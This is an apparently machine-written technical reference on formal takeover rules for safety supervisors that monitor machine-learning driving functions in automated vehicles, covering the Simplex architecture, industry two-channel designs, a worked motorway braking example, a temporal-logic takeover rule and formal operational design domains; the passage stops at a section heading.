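# Formal rules for when a safety supervisor takes control from a machine-learning driving function

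## What a safety supervisor is and what a takeover rule must settle

In automated driving, a *safety supervisor* is a simple, independent system that monitors the machine-learning software normally driving the vehicle (the *driving function*) and can take control from it. The *takeover rule* is the exact condition under which the supervisor takes control. Control engineers used this arrangement before anyone applied it to learned software, and several developers of automated vehicles now use a version of it.

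### A car that fails to brake

Suppose a driving function follows another car along a motorway. Both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 45 metres apart. The car in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared, but the driving function holds its speed. The cars collide about 3.9 seconds later.

A supervisor could prevent this crash by braking, but it has much less than 3.9 seconds to do so. If the following car also brakes at 6 metres per second squared, each car needs 75 metres to stop, so the following car can travel no more than the original 45-metre gap before its brakes come on. At 30 metres per second, that takes 1.5 seconds. After that, braking at this rate cannot prevent the collision, even though the gap is still 38 metres and the impact is more than two seconds away. Delays in the sensors, computer and brakes shorten the available time further.

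A supervisor can also act too early. If it braked hard 0.3 seconds after the car in front began to slow, it would prevent the crash. But in ordinary traffic it would also repeatedly take control from a sound driving function that was about to brake at 0.8 seconds, each time risking a collision from behind. A takeover when the driving function was behaving safely is an *unneeded takeover*, or false positive. A *missed takeover*, or false negative, is one that comes too late or not at all when the driving function was unsafe. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error usually increases the other.

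### Why engineers do not simply verify the driving function

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. An engineer can often state and prove such a property for a conventional braking controller, but doing so for a learned driving function is harder. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an end-to-end system as one that learns the whole mapping from inputs, such as camera images and a route, to a driving action or planned path. No engineer writes the rule "brake when the car in front brakes" into such a system, and training may or may not have produced an equivalent.

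Safety requirements concern objects, distances and movements, while a network computes with pixels and internal numerical features. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives this mismatch as one reason to put explicit descriptions of the scene between the learned model and the checks. It also reports that formal verification scales poorly when applied directly to large models, and that the properties to be verified are hard to specify.

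Testing also leaves a gap. Guan and colleagues describe how a learned policy that strays from the behaviour in its training data enters states that were rare in that data, where its errors can compound. In the motorway case, human drivers seldom close on a braking vehicle at high speed, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. Outputs can also arrive late. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that the software and chips that run neural networks are optimised for average rather than worst-case speed, so the delay varies. If a correct command to brake arrives half a second late, a car at motorway speed travels another 15 metres before it starts to brake.

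### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, avoids the need to verify the complicated part. Its original use was to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment. Nesti and colleagues describe three components:

- a high-performance controller, which does the job well but carries no guarantee of safety;
- a safe controller, which is simple and typically brings the system to a halt or applies classical control methods;
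- a monitor, which selects the controller that is in charge.

To argue that the system is safe, engineers first show that the safe controller can keep it safe from every state within some set. They then show that the monitor always switches to the safe controller before the system leaves that set. If both hold, the system stays safe whatever commands the high-performance controller issues, and engineers don't have to prove anything about the neural network. The argument still depends on the monitor receiving correct information about the state and on the switch happening in time.

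Nesti and colleagues built the architecture twice, for a Furuta pendulum (a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright) and for a small wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. The pendulum's physics is simple enough for them to calculate a region from which the safe controller is certain to recover. For the rover they used a "safety envelope" of limits on speed and on distance to obstacles, which they recommend when equations cannot easily cover every unsafe situation. A car in traffic resembles the rover more than the pendulum, which is why so much of the work on takeover rules concerns how to choose those limits. In both cases the safe controller prevented faults that the learned component would have caused. This is good evidence that the switching works, but laboratory tests provide little evidence of how often a road vehicle would need it.

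They also ran the two controllers in isolated halves of one computer, so that a software crash or cyberattack on the neural network's side could not disable the safe controller. This independence is part of the definition of a supervisor, because a monitor that fails together with the driving function offers no protection.

In automated driving, the high-performance controller is the driving function, and the supervisor consists of the monitor and the safe controller. Other names for the driving function in the literature are the nominal channel, the advanced controller, the commander and the doer.

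### What a takeover leads to

The *fallback* is the simple driving behaviour that the supervisor carries out after a takeover, such as braking in lane or stopping at the roadside. It is meant to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot continue its trip. A stop in the fast lane of a motorway is stable but still risky, so the choice of fallback affects how much protection a takeover gives.

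The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which the developer intends the system to drive. It determines what the takeover rule can assume. For example, the 1.5 seconds in the motorway case assumes a braking rate that would not be possible on an icy road. Leaving the ODD can itself be a reason for takeover. NVIDIA, which sells chips and driving software, writes in its safety report that its products let a vehicle return to a minimal risk condition when it is outside its ODD, for example when sudden heavy rain affects the sensors.

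A *scenario* is the vehicle's behaviour and surroundings over time. Takeover rules need scenarios because a single measurement is seldom enough to tell whether a vehicle is safe. For example, a 38-metre gap is ample behind a car at steady speed but too short behind one that has been braking for 1.5 seconds. Researchers at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, have therefore formally defined takeover in terms of scenarios.

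Much of the literature on driver assistance uses "takeover" for the moment when a human driver resumes control after a request from the car. Here the word always means that a machine supervisor takes control. The human's role differs across the industry's levels of automation. At Level 2, a human supervises the driving throughout. At Level 3, the system drives by itself in some conditions and may ask a human to resume, and at Level 4 it needs no human within its ODD. According to NVIDIA's report, a Level 2 system returns control to the driver after a failure, while Level 3 and Level 4 systems must continue to operate safely and reach a minimal risk condition. A passenger who is reading could hardly look up, understand the scene and brake within 1.5 seconds, and a robotaxi may have nobody on board to ask.

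### Switching and filtering

A supervisor can intervene without taking over completely. In *switching*, the fallback takes full control of steering and braking. In *filtering*, which some researchers call shielding, the driving function stays in control and the supervisor corrects only the commands that would violate a safety condition. Zheng and colleagues allow for both in their version of Simplex.

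On the motorway, a filter would replace the command to hold speed with a command to brake and let the steering command through. The corrections would stop once the driving function issued acceptable commands again. Filtering disturbs the trip less than switching does and needs no separate rule for handing control back. But the vehicle still depends on the driving function for everything the filter does not correct. If the function failed to brake because its network no longer represented the scene correctly, its steering cannot be trusted either. Switching removes that dependence, but the fallback must be able to drive the whole vehicle, and someone must specify when, if ever, the driving function gets control back.

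### The questions a takeover rule must answer

A takeover rule must specify **which signals it uses**. Nesti and colleagues mention the state of the system, the output of the learned controller and the network's internal activity. A rule that uses only speeds and distances can react to a bad command only once it affects the vehicle's motion. A rule that checks the planned path can reject it before the vehicle follows it, provided that the supervisor assesses the surroundings independently. A 2025 recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, illustrates why that independence matters. The recall report published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a Zoox vehicle travelling above 40 mph when a car edges out of a driveway and then stops. The software could predict with unwarranted confidence that the car would keep going, plan a path on that basis and be unable to respond in time.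 A supervisor that relied on the same prediction would have approved the plan, because the prediction made it look safe.

**What threshold applies?** A takeover rule must define "too close" with a number or a formula. The right number depends on speed, road surface and how the rule assumes other drivers will behave.

**How long before harm must the supervisor act?** It must act early enough to allow for the full delay from sensor to brakes. Nesti and colleagues warn that designers must measure this delay precisely, because it can destabilize the system. If the delay is 0.4 seconds, the motorway supervisor has to trigger within 1.1 seconds instead of 1.5.

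A takeover rule must settle what the supervisor does after it takes control, because the threshold has to suit that fallback. A threshold that leaves enough room to brake in lane may leave too little to cross two lanes to the hard shoulder. New obstacles can also appear while the fallback is under way.

**When does control return?** If the same threshold governs takeover and return, a vehicle near the boundary can switch back and forth between two controllers, and Nesti and colleagues warn that this switching can itself make a system unstable. One remedy they name is hysteresis, a stricter condition for return than for takeover. For instance, a supervisor might take over when a gap falls below 40 metres and hand back control only when it exceeds 60 metres. A designer can also rule out return until the vehicle has stopped.

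### Two-channel designs in current vehicles

NVIDIA's product comes closest to the textbook arrangement. *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* (Kani) describes the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end driving system alongside a "parallel classical safety stack", meaning conventionally engineered software for the same task. NVIDIA's (2025) diagram for its Halos safety system shows two possible outcomes, a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan, with "anomalies and uncertainty" and "safety guardrails" as the checks. NVIDIA does not say how much uncertainty triggers the fallback plan, or under what condition the system returns to the learned one. The CLA is a driver-assistance car, so its human driver remains part of the safety concept.

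Waymo runs the largest of these services that publish their mileage, with more than 200 million driverless miles, and it checks each plan before the vehicle carries it out. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths produced by the learned model. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a "hard backstop". However, the layer is itself AI-based, whereas the safety argument for Simplex needs a component simple enough to verify. The layer's independence is also hard to assess, because the 2025 post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same model that generates the paths. Waymo does not state the limits or what the vehicle does after the layer rejects a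 path.

Companies disagree about whether a vehicle needs such a layer. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. The article names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the end-to-end approach, and notes that the standards Waymo favours also protect its head start.

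Zoox (2026) describes an extra collision check that uses its own perception and algorithms to determine whether the main system's planned path is safe or whether to intervene. The driveway case calls for this kind of separation. The check combines geometric, interpretable algorithms with deep learning, according to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*. Zoox measures overall safety in miles per collision, injury and death, but The Next Web (2026) observed that it does not publish its fleet's current figure. Zoox also gives no trigger values for the collision check and no rate of unneeded interventions.

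Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, has published the most explicit switching logic. In the design it presented in late 2024, a Primary system plans a path, a Guardian checks whether that path is valid, and a Fallback system supplies an alternative. The vehicle follows the Primary's path if the Guardian accepts it and the Fallback's path otherwise. Mobileye's investor slides also include a theorem: if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with probability on the order of ε².

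A wrong result requires at least two failures. Either the Primary errs and the Guardian accepts its path, the Primary and the Fallback both err, or the Guardian rejects a good path and the Fallback errs. If the failures are independent, each pair has a probability of at most ε², so the total is at most 3ε². With ε at one in a thousand, that is at most three failures in a million. But if fog blinded all three systems at once, the combination could fail as often as any one of them, once in a thousand. Mobileye's Fallback is a second full self-driving system, which makes it more capable than a controlled stop but harder to verify. The company has published explicit safe distances in its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety driving rules, but in describing the Guardian it mentions only "certain safety and feasibility standards".

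Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, splits the task differently. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Aurora's fault management system monitors the health of the software, sensors and onboard computer, and drives the vehicle to a safe stopping place when it detects a problem. This system might miss the motorway failure, in which every component may be working but the decision is wrong. To make driving decisions, Aurora combines behaviour learned from expert drivers with hand-written constraints, such as not leaving the roadway. These constraints act inside the driving function, so they are not a second channel that could take over from it.

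## Dividing responsibility and defining takeover over driving scenarios

Before writing a takeover rule, a developer must decide which hazards the supervisor should handle. Törngren and colleagues (2018) addressed that question in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, then defined takeover as a condition on scenarios. In their design, the nominal channel is the driving function, and the supervisor channel monitors it and can drive the vehicle in a simpler way. Other researchers have since adopted this structure, but a developer must fill gaps in the takeover rule before using it.

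### Which channel handles which hazard

Törngren and colleagues distinguish four sources of hazardous events:

- random hardware faults, such as a memory chip that fails without warning;
- systematic faults, which are mistakes in design or code that recur whenever the same conditions arise;
- performance limitations, where everything works as built but is not good enough for the situation, as when a network does not recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing;
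- operational situations, where the hazard comes from the traffic or the road, as when another car cuts in.

They then divide these sources between the two channels. The supervisor handles hardware and software faults in the driving function, since a channel with a broken computer cannot be relied on to recover by itself. The driving function handles operational situations first, because responding to other traffic is a large part of driving, and the supervisor is needed only if that response fails. Törngren and colleagues leave undecided which channel should handle performance limitations.

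That is a large omission for a learned driving function, whose typical failure is a performance limitation. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of disengagements, the occasions in supervised road tests when the automated system stops driving. Faults accounted for 14% of them, and 69% came from performance limitations, which ISO 21448, the industry's standard on hazards that arise without a fault, calls "functional insufficiencies". A disengagement is not a crash, so these shares may not hold for accidents, but they suggest that a supervisor responsible only for faults would miss most problems.

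Performance limitations are hard to assign because nothing breaks and no component reports an error. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a monitor would have to know what is actually on the road to detect one. In a supervised test, the human driver supplies that knowledge. Without a driver, the vehicle needs a second channel that perceives or plans differently and a way to compare the two. Even then, a disagreement shows only that at least one channel is wrong. If the supervisor detects a pedestrian and the driving function does not, either the driving function has missed a person or the supervisor has detected one who isn't there.

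In the motorway case, the driving function may have failed to brake because its software crashed or because its network misjudged the car in front. Either way, the remedy and the time available are the same. A developer can therefore make the supervisor responsible for preventing an outcome, such as a collision with the car ahead, whatever caused the failure. This settles the undecided case, as long as the supervisor can detect the hazard independently.

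### Internal and external safety constraints

Törngren and colleagues base takeover on two kinds of condition. An *internal safety constraint* concerns the health of the driving function or the vehicle platform. A developer might require the driving function to deliver a new path every 100 milliseconds, or the brake pressure to stay above a minimum. If an internal constraint fails, the supervisor takes over even when the road is empty.

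An *external safety constraint* sets the limit of acceptable risk in a driving scenario, such as a minimum gap to the car in front. If the driving function fails to brake even though every component is working, only an external constraint can trigger a takeover.

Some supervisors use mainly internal constraints. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes an architecture with a nominal channel, a health monitor that checks data from the vehicle, and a safety channel that brings the vehicle to a safe state. It does not design the monitor, but points to an earlier fault estimator that could serve as one "given appropriate thresholds", and choosing those thresholds is the same problem as writing the takeover rule.

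### Takeover as a condition on scenarios

To define the external boundary, Törngren and colleagues start from a state space, the set of all values that the relevant quantities can take. They divide these quantities into monitored states and controlled states. In the motorway case, the monitored states could be the gap and the speeds of the two cars, and the controlled states could be the acceleration and steering angle that the driving function sets.

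A scenario is a pair of functions of time, (m, c), where m gives the monitored states at each moment and c gives the controlled states. For example, m(1.0) might be "gap 42 m, own speed 30 m/s, lead car's speed 24 m/s", and c(1.0) might be "acceleration zero, steering straight". The two functions are linked, because braking now changes the gap later.

The set D contains all possible scenarios. It includes one in which the lead car brakes and the following car brakes 0.8 seconds later, and one in which the following car never brakes. Within D lies the subset of safe scenarios, for which the estimated risk over the next Δt seconds stays below a limit, R_max. Calling this subset S, the definition reads:

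S = { (m, c) in D : estimated risk of (m, c) over the next Δt seconds < R_max }

Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity. The supervisor must estimate this risk because it has observed m only up to the present and has to predict the rest.

In normal driving, the driving function is responsible for keeping the scenario safe, and the supervisor takes over if the scenario leaves the safe set. If another road user causes a hazard, the driving function may first carry out a safety manoeuvre, such as hard braking. The supervisor takes over if the manoeuvre does not deal with the hazard.

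This definition improves on a fixed distance or speed limit because it applies to any hazard whose risk can be estimated, and because it relies on a prediction instead of a single measurement. It also separates the question of how much risk is acceptable, which a regulator might answer, from the engineering problem of predicting that risk.

### What the definition leaves open

The safe set contains pairs (m, c), but the takeover condition tests only the observations m. One second after the lead car starts to brake, the gap is 42 metres. The following car will stop in time if it brakes now but will crash if it holds its speed. The same observations therefore belong to both a safe and an unsafe scenario, so m alone does not determine whether the pair is in the safe set.

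A developer could interpret the condition in several ways. If m counts as safe when *some* command would avoid harm, the supervisor will wait until only perfect braking can help, which is too late because the brakes take time to respond. If m counts as safe only when *every* command would avoid harm, the supervisor will take over almost permanently, because in traffic there is nearly always some command that would cause a crash. It is more useful to test m together with the command the driving function is issuing. The developer could also test m together with the fallback's commands, which leads to the idea of a recoverable set.

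Nezami, Männel and colleagues (2022), in *A Safe Control Architecture Based on a Model Predictive Control Supervisor*, explicitly include the driving function's command in the takeover rule. At each time step, their supervisor uses the current state and the function's latest command to calculate where the vehicle would be one step later. It searches for a sequence of further commands that would keep the vehicle on the road, clear of obstacles and within its steering and braking limits. If no such sequence exists, the supervisor rejects the command and applies a backup command that it calculated one step earlier, when a solution still existed, and a backup controller takes over.

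As in Simplex, the driving function can be a black box. Nezami and colleagues define a safe state as one from which the vehicle can stay within its limits at all future times, but their search covers only a fixed number of steps. A state can therefore pass the search and still lead to an unavoidable crash just after the last step. Their demonstration was also a simulation of a car avoiding obstacles at 10 metres per second, a third of the speed in the motorway case.

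Volvo placed a supervisor at the same point in the control chain in a project from 2018 to 2023. The supervisor receives the driving function's input to the vehicle, checks whether it leads to safe behaviour and overwrites it if not, according to *High integrity system for ensuring safety of automated driving features*, a summary published by Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova.

**The risk function has no formula.** Törngren and colleagues do not say how to calculate the estimated risk, and without that a value for R_max has no meaning. Hanselaar and colleagues show what filling the gap involves. For each future time step, they multiply the probability of each harmful event by its severity and add up the results:

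risk = Σ (probability of event × severity of event)

They derive the probabilities from conventional measures such as time to collision. For collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, the severity rises from 1 to 2 with the predicted impact speed. They set the limit at 0.25. If a collision is the only possible event, this limit corresponds to a collision probability of 25% for the mildest impact and 12.5% for the most severe.

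Those percentages would seem far too high for a public road if they were measured crash frequencies, but Hanselaar and colleagues describe the limit as approximating "the subjective feeling of unreasonable risk of the experimenter" and tuned it together with the probability formula. This is reasonable for comparing designs in a simulator, but a safety case for a road vehicle would need evidence that a calculated risk of 0.25 corresponds to a known rate of harm.

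**The supervisor must determine who caused the hazard.** The two cases in the takeover logic call for different responses, so the supervisor has to tell them apart while the vehicle is moving. In the motorway scenario, holding speed after the lead car brakes leads to a collision within four seconds, so the scenario leaves the safe set almost at once. The supervisor takes over immediately, perhaps unnecessarily, if it attributes the hazard to the driving function, but leaves the driving function in control if it attributes the hazard to the lead car.

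It is unclear whether the lead car or the driving function is responsible. The lead car created the danger by braking, but the driving function had chosen a gap of only 1.5 seconds. To decide, a supervisor would need a theory of fault in traffic and would have to apply it within a fraction of a second.

The rule sets no limit on how long the supervisor may leave the driving function to carry out its own manoeuvre. A supervisor could therefore follow the rule exactly and still be waiting when the 1.5 seconds run out.

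Nezami and colleagues define some of the missing terms. A *safety event* occurs when the driving function's command would move the vehicle from a safe state to an unsafe one. The *detection lead time* is how far in advance the supervisor predicts this event, and the *reaction time* is how long it needs to take control. Ideally, the two times are equal. If the lead time is shorter, the vehicle will violate its safety limits whatever the supervisor does, and if it is longer, the supervisor may intervene unnecessarily or too early.

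Hanselaar and colleagues calculate a *last safe intervention time*, which is how much longer the vehicle can follow its planned path before an emergency manoeuvre must begin. They replace the part of the planned path after a certain moment with emergency braking and recalculate the risk. They repeat this for progressively later moments until the risk is no longer below the limit.

Their supervisor uses this time to give the driving function a grace period. In one simulated test, the driving function locates a pedestrian too far from the road, while a second driving system gets the position right. When the second system's data first show the danger, 1.6 seconds remain before emergency braking must begin. The supervisor may switch to the second system only once 1.5 seconds remain, so it waits. A tenth of a second later, the driving function still has not corrected its path, and the supervisor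 switches.

### A repaired rule

The following repair is this reference's own. It replaces the question of who caused the hazard with the question of how much time is left, and it uses four quantities:

- *healthy* is true when every internal safety constraint holds;
- L is the time left, meaning how much longer the vehicle can continue under the driving function's present command before the fallback must take effect to keep the estimated risk below R_max;
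- d is the delay between the fallback taking control and its brakes taking effect;
- s is the longest time that the supervisor may need to notice a violation and switch.

If the present command alone keeps the risk below R_max, L is infinite. If the fallback could not keep the risk below R_max even by acting immediately, L is zero. The sum d + s is the reserve that the supervisor must never use up by waiting.

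| Internal constraints | Time left (L) | Who drives |
|---|---|---|
| Any violated | Any value | The supervisor, at once |
| All hold | No limit | The driving function |
| All hold | Limited, but more than d + s | The driving function, which must correct its command before L falls to d + s |
| All hold | d + s or less | The supervisor |

Exactly one row applies at any moment. A formula in metric temporal logic, a notation for stating when things must happen, expresses the two rows that require a takeover:

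G [ (not *healthy* or L ≤ d + s) → F[0, s] *fallback in control* ]

The letter G means "at every moment", and F[0, s] means "at some moment within the next s seconds". The formula therefore requires that whenever an internal constraint fails or the time left falls to the reserve, the fallback takes control within s seconds. Its brakes then take effect at most d seconds later, before the time left runs out.

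For the motorway case, let d be 0.4 seconds and s be 0.1 seconds, so the reserve is 0.5 seconds. The lead car starts to brake at time zero, and the supervisor predicts that it will continue braking to a standstill. The fallback's brakes must come on by 1.5 seconds.

- At 0.3 seconds, the gap is 44.7 metres and L is 1.2 seconds. The driving function keeps control and has another 0.7 seconds in which to respond.
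- At 0.8 seconds, the gap is 43.1 metres and L is 0.7 seconds. A sound driving function now commands full braking. Even if its brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond, the car stops 9 metres short of the one in front. L then has no limit, and the supervisor does not intervene. A failed driving function still holds its speed and has 0.2 seconds left.
- At 1.0 seconds, the gap is 42 metres and L has fallen to 0.5 seconds. The fallback takes control by 1.1 seconds and its brakes come on by 1.5 seconds, so the car stops just as it reaches the car in front. A real rule would add a margin.

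The supervisor in this example avoids both the unneeded takeover at 0.3 seconds and the missed one at 1.5 seconds, without deciding whose fault the situation was. Because it does not assign fault, it also leaves control with a driving function that repeatedly creates hazards and then escapes them, although this behaviour suggests that something is wrong. A developer could count such episodes and treat too many of them as a violated internal constraint.

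L depends on the present command, not the planned path, because the driving function may not brake as planned. Suppose the driving function plans to hold its speed until 1.4 seconds and then brake. If it follows this plan, it is safe, with 3 metres to spare. But if it changes its plan at 1.4 seconds and continues to hold its speed, only 0.1 seconds remain, less than the brakes need to respond. Under a rule based on the present command, the supervisor prevents this by taking over at 1.0 seconds. The supervisor would also take over from a driving function that would have braked at 1.4 seconds.

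The prediction period, Δt, must be long enough for the fallback to bring the vehicle to a stop. In the motorway case, Δt is 6.5 seconds, made up of 1.5 seconds before the brakes come on and 5 seconds of braking. If a developer chose 3 seconds instead, the supervisor would calculate at 0.9 seconds that the brakes could wait until about 3.4 seconds, rather than the true limit of 1.5 seconds, because the resulting collision would fall outside the prediction period.

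A supervisor that takes control when the vehicle starts and never gives it back would satisfy the formula, so the two rows of the table that leave the driving function in control are also needed. The formula also requires only that the takeover be prompt, and a prompt takeover may still come too late. If the cars had been only 12 metres apart, L would have dropped from "no limit" to 0.4 seconds as soon as the lead car braked, which is already less than the reserve. To exclude such cases, the risk estimate must allow for sudden braking before it happens, which is the purpose of a safe distance.

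### Where the constraints come from

Törngren and colleagues conclude that deriving safety constraints that cover all hazards is the hard part. The takeover logic fits on half a page, but it reacts only to hazards that someone has thought of and turned into a measurable condition. They suggest that a well-controlled ODD makes the task easier. For example, a developer could perhaps list every kind of encounter on a fenced road used only by automated trucks, which would be impossible in a city centre.

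For internal constraints, a developer can build on a procedure the car industry already uses. ISO 26262, the industry's standard on faults in electrical and electronic systems, requires manufacturers to identify hazards and rate them from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Engineers then draw a *fault tree*, a diagram of how individual failures combine to produce each hazard.

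Conejo, Puig and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*, automatically convert these documents into a working supervisor. A behaviour tree is a program structure that runs checks in a fixed order and selects an action from the results. The conversion is direct because both trees use the same logic. If a hazard requires several failures at once, the program requires every check to be positive, and if any one failure is enough, it stops at the first positive check.

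Another layer links each hazard to a response for the current driving conditions. One example hazard is that the control software departs from the planned path or speed. On a one-lane road in heavy traffic and bad weather, with pedestrians trying to cross, this hazard has the highest rating, D, and the response is emergency braking. The program checks for the highest-rated hazards first so that it detects them soonest.

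Conejo and colleagues, several of whom work for Renault, installed the supervisor in an automated Renault Mégane and deliberately introduced faults, singly in 47 tests and several at once in 33. On average, it identified the correct fault in 94% of cases, with mean delays between 0.10 and 0.15 seconds. In most of the errors, it mistook one fault for another. It mistook only one of the seven fault types for normal operation, in 6% of that fault's tests. For a takeover rule, missing a fault matters more than misidentifying one, because a wrong diagnosis can still trigger the right response.

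The tests also revealed weaknesses in the supervisor. It reported a fault in 2% of the fault-free tests, which would be far too often in daily traffic. It can identify only one failure at a time. The check for exceeding the speed limit or the planned speed initially produced many false alarms, because the car briefly exceeded its new target speed whenever the software decided to slow down for an obstacle or a sharp bend. The engineers had to allow the excess speed to last for a certain time before the check counted it as a fault, but allowing too long would delay the detection of real faults.

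A more basic limit is that the checks in the example test only whether the car follows its planned path and speed. A learned driving function that misjudges the car in front, plans to hold its speed and then does so exactly passes these checks. The method therefore gives a developer a traceable way to derive internal constraints, but not the external constraints needed for performance limitations.

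### What later designs did with the proposal

KTH built the architecture into AD-EYE, its simulation platform for automated driving. The AD-EYE project page cites the 2018 paper as the description of the platform's safety channel. The work was part of AutoDrive, a project that aimed to make automated driving "as safe as flying". Vinnova's *Advancing fail-aware, fail-safe, and fail-operational electronic systems for fully automated driving* reports that KTH verified the supervisor on AD-EYE and that it inspired the safety concept of an automated bus. The summary gives no rates of missed or unneeded takeovers.

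The proposal then became one of the industry's standard designs. The Autonomous, a group of companies and researchers started by the supplier TTTech Auto, compared published architectures in a late 2023 report. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), the most suitable ones combined a "doer" that drives, a "checker" that monitors it and a fallback. The group found that a key challenge was making these parts sufficiently independent.

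*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models how four designs from that report, including AD-EYE, could fail on a motorway. It describes the external constraints as a "permissive envelope", a set of limits that the supervisor continuously updates from its own simplified perception. If the driving function violates the envelope, a separate fallback unit takes control. Because the fallback is separate, a fault in the monitor does not necessarily disable it. If the supervisor channel fails, the driving function stops the vehicle itself, a case that a takeover rule can easily omit.

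In Drago and colleagues' model, disaster can occur either because the envelope is too permissive and lets an unsafe path through, or because the fallback produces an unsafe path after a takeover. An envelope that is too restrictive causes an unneeded takeover instead. They represent a wrong envelope as a component failure that occurs at a constant rate. This is useful for comparing architectures, but the rate is an input to the model, so a developer cannot use the results to decide where to draw the envelope.

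Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, found the architecture well argued but criticised it because it can only switch between normal and degraded driving. It cannot pass the supervisor's information to the driving function. If a sensor's range has halved, for example, driving more slowly would often be better than stopping. Nolte and colleagues want a vehicle to have both options. They note that adapting its driving decisions may take seconds, while critical errors need a much faster response, which may require a separate fallback.

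Hanselaar and colleagues' Safety Shell runs two or more complete driving systems side by side and checks every planned path against every system's view of the surroundings. Its supervisor first tries to switch to another system that can continue the journey, rather than to a simple fallback, and uses emergency braking only as a last resort. They compared the Safety Shell in simulation with a conventional design with one driving function, one monitor and an emergency stop.

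When only the main driving function was wrong, both designs avoided every collision. The Safety Shell also completed every journey, but the conventional design never did, because its logic disengages the driving function after an intervention. When the monitor wrongly detected a pedestrian in the lane, the conventional design braked at 8 metres per second squared and the Safety Shell at 0.2. When the main driving function and the monitor both missed the same object, both designs crashed every time. Adding a third system that detected the object prevented those crashes.

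These results support using a grace period and a more capable alternative to braking. They come from ten types of test at speeds up to 90 km/h, and Hanselaar and colleagues warn against generalising them to all driving. Like Mobileye's Fallback, the alternative systems are harder to verify than a controlled stop, and the designers know of no method for measuring how different two systems are.

*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) adds a Simplex-style supervisor to a learned model that turns camera images and text into a driving path. If either of two conditions fails, a simple controller takes over for a minimum period, reduces speed by 40% and makes no lane changes. Neither condition triggered a takeover in the benchmark, so any effect the supervisor had came from separate limits on steering and throttle that applied during normal driving. The benchmark therefore reveals little about the takeover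 rule, because the conditions may have been well chosen and no takeover needed, or they may have been too lax to detect the need for one.

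## Writing the operational design domain so that a computer can check it

The repaired rule keeps a reserve of 0.5 seconds, which is enough in the motorway case because both cars can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Suppose the road is wet and the following car can brake at only 4, while the car in front, on better tyres, still brakes at 6. The following car now needs 112.5 metres to stop instead of 75, so its brakes must come on within 0.25 seconds of the car in front starting to slow. The rule therefore fails in this case if the supervisor needs 0.5 seconds, even though it is sound on a dry road.

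Any proof that the supervisor takes control early enough holds only for a stated operational design domain (ODD). ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, treats defining the ODD as the first step in establishing what a driving system can and cannot do.

Leaving the ODD is a takeover condition because the developer has no evidence that the driving function is safe outside it, even if every component works and no obstacle is near. The fallback's proof usually covers the same conditions, so a supervisor that waits until the vehicle is outside the ODD may hand control to a fallback that nobody has shown to work there. The supervisor must either take control before the vehicle reaches the boundary or have a fallback that works in a wider range of conditions than the driving function does.

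### From prose to constraints

A computer cannot check the operational design domain "motorway, dry, up to 90 km/h" because two of its terms are ambiguous. "Dry" could mean that no rain is falling or that no water is lying on the road, and "90 km/h" could be the car's speed or the posted limit.

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a mathematical model that forces a developer to settle such questions. It starts with the *operational domain*, meaning the surroundings in which vehicles drive. A list of attributes A₁ to Aₙ describes this domain, and each attribute has a data type D, the set of values it can take. The operational domain is every possible combination of those values:

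OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A *statement* compares one attribute with one value, as in "road type = motorway". An ODD specification joins statements with "and" and "not", and the ODD is the set of combinations of attribute values that make the specification true. The *current operational domain* is the combination at the vehicle's present time and place. Monitoring the ODD means inserting the current values into the specification and checking whether the result is true.

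Developers can take the attributes from ISO 34503, the international standard for specifying ODDs. It groups them under scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which include other traffic and the vehicle itself. Shakeri points out that this is a taxonomy of the operational domain rather than of the ODD itself, because the standard lists what can vary and each developer decides which values the system can handle.

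Even a careful translation can change the meaning. One of Shakeri's examples allows driving "up to" 60 km/h in prose, but its formula requires a speed below 60, so the formula excludes a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h, which the prose allows.

The following invented ODD adds two attributes to the motorway description:

| Attribute | Possible values | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| road | motorway, regional, rural | = motorway |
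| surface | dry, wet, snow, ice | = dry |
| speed | 0 to 200 km/h | ≤ 90 |
| visibility | 0 to 2,000 m | ≥ 150 |
| grip | 0 to 1 | ≥ 0.65 |

Grip is the friction coefficient between tyre and road. Braking at 6 metres per second squared requires a grip of about 0.61, so the takeover rule depends on the assumption in the last line.

### Checking the description with a solver

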